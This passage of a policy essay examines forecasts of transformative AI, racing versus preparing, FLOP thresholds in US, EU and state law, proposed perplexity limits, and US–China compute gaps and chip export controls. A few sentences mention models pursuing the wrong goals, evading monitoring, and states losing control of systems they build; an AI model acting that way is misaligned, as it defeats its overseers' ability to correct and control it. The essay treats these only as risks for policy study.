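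OpenAI's incentives are mixed too. In September it published figures on how AI was accelerating its work, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

EU legislators took the possibility of self-improving AI into account before there was much evidence for it. A recital in the AI Act, which became law in 2024, lists models that train other models among the risks that developers of the largest models should consider. The evidence from 2026 supports only the weaker claim that AI is doing a substantial and growing part of the routine work of AI research and has probably sped up progress at one leading company. Nobody has shown that this speedup will sustain itself when the remaining work is choosing what to try.

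### From capability to power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case against a quick economic transformation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products and getting people and organisations to adopt them, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. A hospital cannot adopt a diagnostic system as fast as a laboratory can train one, because it has to test the system, change how staff work and settle who is liable for mistakes. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and production around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades as well.

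Surveys from 2026 mostly fit this. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December. Gallup found that 16% of US employees use it at work every day. In McKinsey's survey, the share of companies that saw any effect from AI on operating profit stayed at 37%, in a year when the top score on Epoch's index rose faster than its trend.

Two explanations for slow adoption lead to different forecasts. If organisations are slow to change, better models won't speed up adoption much. If the models are still too unreliable to trust with a whole job, as Hong's results suggest, a more reliable model could spread quickly, since it would need less supervision and less redesign of the work around it. The profit figures are consistent with both explanations.

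The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people had already taken up chatbots quickly, even in cautious professions such as medicine, and that AI used to improve AI does not have to wait for customers. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with the main contributors to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. The two groups agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it reached a strong form of AGI, and that a strong AGI deployed soon would not be normal. Their remaining disagreement was largely about whether and when such a system would exist, which depends in large part on the claims about progress and automated research.

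A state could gain a good deal of military power from a few thousand specialists using AI for hacking, chip design or weapons research, even if most offices carried on as before. GDPx, a benchmark of valuable professional tasks, deliberately leaves out industries such as government and real estate. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) explains that AI's effects are very uneven across the economy and that the best model is already not worth its price for many tasks. It predicts that the unevenness will grow. Such unevenness would make national productivity figures a poor warning signal for a ministry of defence.

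Even so, an idea has to become a working weapon. Rendall and his co-authors review fears that advanced AI could weaken nuclear deterrence by finding an enemy's hidden submarines and mobile missiles, or by making an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replied that rivals could use countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Nobody can test either claim with today's models, and a general who waits for proof may get it too late. The risk is a reason to watch particular military capabilities closely, but it doesn't show that general progress in AI will translate quickly into power.

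In its 2025 AI action plan, the White House predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will "reap broad economic and military benefits". But it also asks the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing how far the US and its rivals have adopted AI in national security, which makes sense only if adoption can lag behind invention.

### Whether being first lasts

Leads in AI have so far been short. From September 2024 to June 2026, thirteen models set a new record on Epoch AI's index, ten of them made by OpenAI. Google DeepMind took the record twice, holding it for 16 days and 23 days, and Anthropic took it in June 2026. OpenAI's ten records suggest that one firm can repeatedly regain the lead, but its rivals were never far behind. The best Chinese models were only months behind in mid-2026, and Negele and colleagues put European companies 6 to 12 months behind the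 frontier in late 2025.

Those who expect a lasting lead say that AI will speed up its own development. At the current pace, a six-month lead equals about 7 points on the index. If progress became ten times as fast and the follower stayed six months behind, the gap would be about 70 points, compared with about 48 points between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude Fable 5.2. The idea of a decisive lead therefore depends almost entirely on AI research becoming much faster than METR's estimate of roughly twice the old rate.

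It also requires the follower to stay behind. A rival may speed up by the same method, or steal the model. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. A leader could try to use its advantage before it disappeared, but would have to know that it was ahead, and by how much.

The difficulty of knowing can worsen the *security dilemma*, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950. Measures that one state takes to make itself safer can make others feel less safe, so they respond, and all of them end up worse off. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart, because the same model can find a flaw in a network for people who want to repair it and for people who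 want to break in. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could look at the same facts and each believe it was ahead, or each believe it was about to fall behind, and either belief could make a crisis more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues also argue that racing adds the risk that a state cuts corners on safety and loses control of the system it builds.

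This argument also has a weakness, because if a rival is already racing, restraint doesn't remove the danger and may leave the restrained country worse off. China's actions therefore matter a great deal. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The Chinese government's main AI policy of 2025, "AI Plus", concentrates on adoption. It aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

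Chinese companies have different ambitions from the state. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced in September 2025 that the company was working towards superintelligence, and DeepSeek's founder has long described AGI as his goal. The state could also adopt that aim later, or pursue it in secret. Jacob Helberg, a member of the US-China commission and an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, told Reuters when the commission's 2024 report came out that China was racing towards AGI. Palantir sells software to the US military, which is a reason to ask for his evidence. His claim could still be true, but what China has published supports it poorly.

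### What researchers expected

Governments sometimes turn to surveys of researchers because they include many people who don't work for AI companies. In the largest, conducted in 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. The 2023 respondents were also asked when AI could automate every occupation, and that forecast was 2116. Doing all tasks and doing all jobs are nearly the same thing, so the gap of almost seventy years comes more from how people react to the question's wording than from any difference in what AI would have to do.

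The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published another much-quoted survey in March 2025. A panel of researchers, convened by the society's president to write about the future of the field, surveyed the wider community and received 475 responses, 67% of them from academics and about half from North America. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% of respondents said this was unlikely or very unlikely.

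People who chose to answer the survey may not represent the field, and academics may underrate methods that only companies can afford to try. The bigger problem is that the question covered only one route to AGI and gave no date. A respondent could expect scaling to fail and some new method to succeed within five years. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. Some respondents may have thought only of making models larger, whereas much of the progress since then has come from training models to reason. The survey is good evidence that many researchers in early 2025 doubted the industry's approach, but it is weak evidence about how near they thought AGI was, and it can't account for progress made since.

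In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, began regularly surveying a panel of several hundred experts. In the first results, published that November, the median expert expected that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity or the car. That would make AI transformative, but much more slowly than the companies expect. The survey's questions are more useful than those in earlier work because some come due every few months, so the institute can learn which experts forecast accurately.

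### Scoring the forecasts

Some forecasts by firms and sceptics have already come due. Anthropic's is the most useful because it was specific and reached the government directly. In March 2025 the company told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It described systems that would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every digital interface that a remote worker uses, work alone on tasks for hours, days or even weeks like a highly capable employee, and control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools.

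By December 2026, AI has the first ability in mathematics, but whether it has it in most other disciplines is harder to establish. Agents can already use a browser, write code and operate ordinary software. The employee comparison has not come true, since none of the models that Hong tested met an employer's standard and OpenAI's agents finished only about a third of the four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. The fourth ability has the least evidence. The forecast was therefore roughly right about intellect and too early about reliability, though the forecast period has a few months left. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

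| Forecast | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025: "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 | Partly right, and still open |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Wrong for software in general; he later said it was true inside Anthropic |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025: agents may join the workforce and materially change companies' output in 2025 | Too early |
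| Altman, June 2025: systems that find novel insights will probably arrive in 2026 | Right |
| Altman, autumn 2025: an automated "research intern" by September 2026 | Right by OpenAI's own definition |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind: ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution | Too vague |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta, January 2022: even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn that an object on a table moves with the table | Wrong |
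| LeCun, March 2025: scaling language models will not give human-level AI within two years | Not due until March 2027 |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist, March 2022: deep learning "is hitting a wall" | Wrong, if it was a forecast at all |
| Marcus, January 2025: no AGI in 2025 | Right by most definitions |

The verdict on OpenAI's forecast of a "research intern" depends heavily on who gives it. OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. Gear Live (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment. OpenAI had found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. Its definition allows for that, but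 many people who heard the original forecast probably imagined something more independent.

Altman's workforce prediction failed in a different way. Agents arrived in 2025, but when Negele and colleagues reviewed the evidence at the end of that year, some surveys suggested productivity gains and others found a negligible effect.

Hassabis's claim is popular with journalists, and Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reports that he makes it regularly. The claim includes no date and no way to measure impact, so nothing could show that it was wrong. Some sceptics' claims that AI is "hitting a wall" are also impossible to disprove, because they can respond to any progress by saying the limit is a little further on.

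At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus publicly bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not manage at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing Pulitzer-quality books and converting written mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check. OpenAI's October release contained formal versions of many proofs, so Marcus may well lose on that task. The bet is a good model for governments that want usable forecasts because a panel will settle it.

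Ten famous forecasts are not a fair sample, and a different selection would change the tally. In this set, the companies were better at predicting what models would be able to do than when that would change ordinary work. When the sceptics were wrong, it was mostly because they called something impossible shortly before a model did it. An official might reasonably give more weight to a developer's forecast of next year's test scores than to its forecast of next year's economy.

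### Racing and preparing

Governments have drawn two different conclusions from the idea that transformative AI is near. The American one is to race. The White House plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, and its introduction compares AI to the space race, as another contest America has to win. President Trump later wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Congress has not created the AGI programme that the commission proposed. Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 and compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI in scientific research.

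The space race is an awkward precedent, because landing on the moon first brought the United States prestige but did not stop the Soviet Union from matching American missiles. A country that wants to win an AI race in the stronger sense needs all four premises to hold. If an official gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all four hold is 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

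A probability of 24% might still justify a lot of spending. In Clifford's asymmetric bet, anything above 10% was enough when the loss *L* was nine times the waste *W*. But racing can do harm even when the premises are true, by frightening a rival or weakening safety. If *H* is the expected size of that harm, racing is worthwhile only if *pL* > (1 − *p*)*W* + *H*. With *L* at 9, *W* at 1 and *H* at 3, the threshold rises from 10% to 40%, so 24% is no longer enough. These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks China is certain to race will put *H* close to zero. People who disagree about racing largely disagree about *H*, and a forecast of AI progress can't settle that.

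European proposals have leaned towards preparing. Negele and colleagues, from RAND, the Centre for Future Generations and several universities, reviewed about 300 sources and concluded that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They open with the Commission's statements, including von der Leyen's remark about human reasoning, as signs that the assumption is spreading, then examine the forecasts and possible bottlenecks themselves. They found that the EU's strategies were ambitious but poorly coordinated, and that its awareness of frontier AI was limited.

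Their main recommendation is only that the Commission president request an AGI Preparedness Report, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. It would cover how Europe can benefit from AGI without becoming dependent on others, how its institutions can cope with rapid change, and how it can help keep the world stable.

Preparing in this sense rests on much weaker assumptions than racing does. It makes sense if fast progress is a serious possibility and the consequences would be large, whoever develops transformative AI first. If AI stalls, the EU will have spent only what it took to produce a report and inform some officials. Preparation can become more expensive, however. Negele and colleagues also list Europe's 5% share of the world's AI computing infrastructure among its weaknesses, and a government that tries to raise that share is also assuming that computing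 power decides who leads.

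## The assumption that computing power decides who leads

People who believe in compute primacy usually make four claims at once: that more compute makes AI models more capable, that compute is a fair measure of a model's capability, that the country with the most compute leads in AI, and that a government can control this lead by controlling chips. Any of these could be true while another is false, and they support different policies. A legal threshold in FLOP works only if compute is a fair measure of capability, whereas a public data centre could be worth building even if it isn't. An export ban works only if compute is important and hard to get by another route.

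### Scaling laws

The evidence that compute causes capability comes mainly from *scaling laws*, equations that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The equations predict *loss*, which measures how badly a model guesses the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. Lower loss is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes on varying amounts of text. They found that when a developer divides its compute well between model size and data, loss follows a simple formula:

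*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)ᵅ, with α ≈ 0.05

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute and *C*₀ is a constant that depends on the text and how the developer splits it into tokens. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10 to the power of −0.05, or about 0.89, which cuts it by about a tenth. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

Small falls in loss have come with large changes in what models can do. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists figures from OpenAI that put GPT-4's loss at about 0.91. The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, a sixth lower. Nobody could have predicted the mathematics from the formula. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which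 capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

The experiments are good evidence that more compute causes lower loss, because the researchers changed the amount of compute themselves and measured the loss. They are weaker evidence about the future. Loss cannot fall to zero, because some text, such as a stranger's phone number, is unpredictable to any model. Later versions of the formula add a floor, and only the part of the loss above it shrinks with compute. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a scaling law as a description of the range that researchers have tested, warns against reading it as a universal theorem, and notes that different ranges can have different slopes.

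How developers divide compute between model size and training text also matters. Kaplan and colleagues advised a developer with ten times more compute to make its model 5.5 times larger and give it only 1.8 times more text. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Kaplan's team had planned every training run for the same amount of text and used results from partway through to estimate how models would perform with less. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made models trained on less text look worse than they would have if their runs had been planned for that amount, and contributed to the advice to favour size.

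To test their conclusion, the researchers trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, an older DeepMind model. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.5% on a broad test of exam questions, more than seven percentage points above Gopher, and took less compute to run. For two years, developers who followed the best published evidence had been using their compute inefficiently.

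AI progress depends on better algorithms as well as more computing power. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on compute, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three. Together, these make *effective compute* grow about tenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, which suits growth that multiplies, algorithms account for about 45% of that growth. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a higher estimate the report also cites, their share is about 58%. So compute does cause capability, but chips and the money to buy them explain only about half of the recent growth in effective compute, and developers usually need chips to find better algorithms too.

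### Counting a model's FLOP

Anyone who knows a model's size and the length of its training text can estimate its training compute:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from two steps in training. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The computer then goes backwards through the model to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more, for a total of six.

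Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These numbers are close to those of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Such a model exceeds the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for possible systemic risk but falls below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's frontier rules.

The estimate is a decent measure of effort, but it can be a badly misleading measure of capability. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. With the smaller number, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the figure for the Llama-sized model. V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and beat it on most tasks in DeepSeek's published tests.

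The formula also leaves out much of what developers now do. Scaling laws describe only *pretraining*, the text-prediction stage, and not *reinforcement learning*, a later stage that rewards the model for results such as a solved problem or working code. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, so a customer can sometimes get a better result from the same model by paying for more thinking. Developers also use compute inefficiently in training to save it later. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the well-known rule of 20 training tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss with a fixed amount of training compute. A developer that expects many customers may train a small model on far more text than that, because a small model is cheap to run.

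### FLOP thresholds in law

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a federal FLOP threshold, requiring companies to report on models they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, point out that the order was justified by possible effects, such as helping amateurs make biological weapons or hack computers, but its reporting requirement depended on an input, computing power. The order did not explain why it chose 10²⁶, which it described as a stopgap until the Commerce Department could write a better definition. The threshold was roughly five times Epoch AI's estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, the best model then on sale. It seems to have marked the next generation of models rather than a level at which anyone had observed danger.

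EU legislators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ that December. The Commission said this would capture the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so outsiders' estimates were the only public evidence of which models the threshold would cover. The AI Act leaves some room for correction. A company above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing such a risk or change the threshold without a new law.

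President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office in January 2025, but two states have adopted its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold. Both laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether the definition needs updating. Unusually, this makes a named body responsible for noticing when the assumption fails. The federal government has since moved away from FLOP thresholds, and the access framework of June 2026 selects models by their results on a classified hacking test.

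Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so legislators who fix a number are claiming to know which abilities appear at which scale. Cohere's models were smaller than the leaders', so it is not obvious what the company stood to gain from her argument. The rate of algorithmic progress supports her. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, matching a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the European threshold.

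Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to worries of this kind in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They pointed out that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, that outsiders can check it, and that a threshold spares small companies because reaching it is expensive. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, which would cost around $140 million at $2 an hour. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use a threshold as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, and opposed using it to decide what safety measures a model needs.

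Hooker and Heim disagree less than they seem to about using computing thresholds as a filter. A crude filter is acceptable if someone examines the models it catches and someone else looks for those it misses. The European law provides for both, at least on paper. The Californian definition relies on the threshold alone, so a dangerous model that needed only 10²⁵ FLOP would not be covered until the legislature changed the text.

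### What OpenAI and Anthropic would measure

AI companies don't agree on a common measure either. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that all developers measure their models by *perplexity*, which is the loss in another form. A perplexity of four means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's results as a start. He also suggested common limits on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI.

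Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's forecast that "further transformative capabilities" should appear once the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Under the 2020 formula, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about seven times the compute if methods stayed the same. This estimate is very rough because OpenAI measured its models on different text. If OpenAI found a better algorithm, it would need less compute, and a FLOP threshold would not capture the improvement. For a regulator, the main advantage of a limit on loss is that it would capture such improvements.

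Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three reasons not to base a limit on it. A Chinese news report on his article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), sets them out with his figures. First, loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but a capability score of 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, companies could change their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. Third, a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models that pursue the wrong goals.

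The history of OpenAI's models supports him on the first point. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, so nearly all the progress in between came from other training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149. Pretraining began improving sharply again with GPT-5.3.

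In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit. He compared open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, built on base models of equal perplexity. Their scores still rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov cautions that they may not, especially if a cap pushed every developer into the kinds of training it did not restrict.

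Both companies have a stake in the choice. As Davidmanheim explains, Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so each token is easier to guess and Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit. A badly designed cap would therefore restrict Anthropic first. That gives Kaplan a motive to object, but his best evidence concerns OpenAI's models, and the tokenisation problem is a flaw in the measure regardless of who raises it. OpenAI gave competitors a clearer view of its progress by publishing the figures, which counts a little in its favour.

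The companies disagree about how to judge a trained model, so officials who want to follow their advice on measurement will have to choose between them. Neither Pachocki nor Kaplan proposed limiting FLOP, the quantity that the laws in California, New York and the EU count. Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

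### From compute to a national lead

The United States has far more AI compute than China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis, estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite pictures to work out how much power the buildings could use, then combined that with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much compute. A companion analysis, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and stay about four years behind until 2030.

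If compute alone decided who leads, then with effective compute growing tenfold a year, a country with the same algorithms and a fourteenth of the compute would be about 14 months behind, and one with a twenty-fifth would be about 17 months behind. The best Chinese models were three to eight months behind in mid-2026, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months. Chinese companies are therefore behind, as the assumption implies, but by much less than the difference in hardware would suggest.

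Part of the explanation is that neither comparison captures all the compute Chinese companies can use, since they also own Nvidia chips and rent computing abroad. *Distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, accounts for some of the rest. It lets the developer gain abilities that somebody else paid to discover. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. Leading developers also use much of their compute to serve customers and run experiments, so a national total is a poor guide to the size of the largest training run.

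Heim and others have a good reply to the argument from DeepSeek's efficiency. When algorithms improve, a company with few chips can match last year's best model, but a company with many chips can use the same improvement to build a better one. Following is also cheaper than leading, since a follower knows that the result is possible. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He had an interest in seeing the ban lifted, but that interest itself suggests that chips matter.

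Compute may matter more if AI takes over more research. A laboratory that relies on AI agents is limited by how many it can run at once rather than by which researchers it can hire, so the leader's hardware would also speed up its search for better algorithms. The 14-fold gap could then produce a larger lead in models than it does now, though we can't tell how much larger from current evidence of research acceleration.

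Some government-linked researchers build this assumption into their models. Clancy and Naugle (2026) work at a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security and at Sandia National Laboratories. Their paper, *AI Sovereignty*, models competition between states on the assumption that a nation's AI power depends on its total zettaFLOPS (a zettaFLOPS is 10²¹ operations a second), and it leaves out improvements that make training more efficient. They acknowledge that these choices are debatable, and they also count the frontier models a country can field. But they compare AI to fighter aircraft, where a small fleet of the latest generation can beat a larger fleet of old ones. By that comparison, total compute is an incomplete measure, because it shows how much computing power a country has but not how advanced its AI is.

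Electricity supply complicates comparisons of total computing power. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's huge expansion of power supply could help it narrow the gap. Plentiful electricity helps a company compensate for less efficient chips by running more of them, but it doesn't help a company that can't get the chips. Cottier and Bye's figures suggest that chips are currently scarcer than electricity in China.

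### Public money for compute

Governments without a large chip industry have mostly responded by trying to buy compute. The Commission planned 100,000 chips for each gigafactory, about as many as the world's largest AI cluster, Musk's first Colossus, had in late 2024. With Nvidia's current B300 chips, each of which Cottier and Bye count as about 2.5 H100s, a gigafactory would have about 22% of the computing power Colossus 2 has today, and it is unlikely to open before 2028. Later chips would raise that share, but Colossus 2 will grow too. To train the world's best model, the EU would probably need one much larger facility instead of several of this size.

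The gigafactories make more sense as a way for European researchers and companies to train specialised models without depending on American cloud providers. How well they do this depends on who rents them and at what price, which scaling laws can't predict. Data centres also need a lot of electricity, which adds to the cost of the chips. The EU wants to triple its data centre capacity in five to seven years, and Shrishak and Birhane note that data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. Ireland hosts many data centres, mostly for American cloud companies, but has no frontier developer, so the amount of compute in a country can be a misleading measure of its position in AI.

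In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the British government turned Clifford's twentyfold target for 2030 into 420 "AI exaFLOPs", a measure of low-precision speed. If compute per pound grows 1.5 times a year, the same money will buy about 7.6 times as much compute after five years, so the expansion needs only about 2.6 times the spending. But the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Genewein and colleagues, which would multiply it by about 1,000 over five years. At that rate, Britain's compute would shrink by a factor of about fifty relative to the largest training runs, even after the twentyfold expansion.

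This is a serious problem only if the machines are meant to compete with frontier developers. Academics who study medical images or test other people's models may get excellent value from hardware that is well behind the frontier. A ministry that says the purchase will make the country a leader in AI is making a much stronger claim, which its own target contradicts.

### Controlling chips

Since October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China, the United States has acted on the belief that it can control AI through hardware. Ben Buchanan, then a researcher at Georgetown University, had supplied much of the reasoning in a 2020 paper on the "AI triad" of data, algorithms and compute. According to Gupta and Reddie, he argued that data was overrated as a strategic advantage, while advanced chips came from few places and the government could restrict their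 export. Buchanan later advised the Biden White House on AI.

To apply that reasoning, officials restricted chips with a processing score of 4,800 or more that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. These thresholds closely matched Nvidia's A100, its leading data centre chip at the time, which scored 4,992 and connected at exactly 600. Nvidia soon sold Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower connections, including the H800 on which DeepSeek trained V3. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the test of connection speed and restricted those chips too.

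The Biden administration went further in January 2025 with the *AI Diffusion Rule*, which gave close allies easy access to advanced chips, set quotas for most other countries and kept the ban on exports to rivals. The rule also restricted exports of the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, which it called a burden on industry and bad for diplomacy. In December 2025 it allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. The H200's processing score is more than three times the 2022 limit.

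The evidence on whether the controls work varies across the supply chain. The controls have had the most effect on the machines that make chips. Somala and Bye explain that Huawei's manufacturer cannot pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's because it lacks the most advanced lithography equipment, which prints circuits on silicon. They say Chinese replacements probably won't arrive until after 2030. Huawei's 2026 flagship chip has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022.

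The controls are much less effective when a company only needs to use a chip, not own it. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post, says that China will have remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100s through foreign cloud services in 2026, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Somala and Bye's figures imply that Huawei's total production in 2026 will be equivalent to about 750,000 H100s. If both estimates are right, Chinese companies can rent more computing power abroad than their main domestic supplier makes in a year.

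The controls still have some use when Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, because the supplier's government can stop the service and a cloud company could report who is training what. But because of renting, officials can't infer how much compute China has from the number of chips it has imported or made.

### Who gains from counting compute

Gupta and Reddie argue that firms' interests have shaped this whole approach. They say US officials never defined the harm they wanted to prevent, and so ended up regulating compute itself, which had been a rough indicator of danger. Gupta and Reddie call the result an "LLM (large language model) mirage", the belief that a system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into building it. Once policy focused on chips and data centres, they argue, the companies that owned them gained influence over what regulators measured, and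 security decisions became negotiations about industry. They cite the H200 sales and the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule as examples.

Their best evidence against compute as a measure of danger is military. Ukraine uses small models, with millions of parameters, on modest hardware at the front. The Chinese-made Zhousidun dataset trains systems to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Training such systems takes far less compute than any FLOP threshold set in law. This is a strong objection to using thresholds to prevent the military use of AI, although supporters of thresholds mostly worry about other dangers, such as general-purpose models that help people make biological weapons.

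The argument about interests is less well supported. Commerce cited the burden on industry when it withdrew the Diffusion Rule, so commercial concerns clearly mattered when the US loosened its controls, but this is much weaker evidence about why the US adopted them. Chip sellers lost revenue from the original restrictions, while other firms gained. Gupta and Reddie also say that smaller laboratories struggle to bear the costs of rules based on compute. That point applies more to the quotas for whole countries than to the state laws, since few small laboratories can spend $140 million on a training run.

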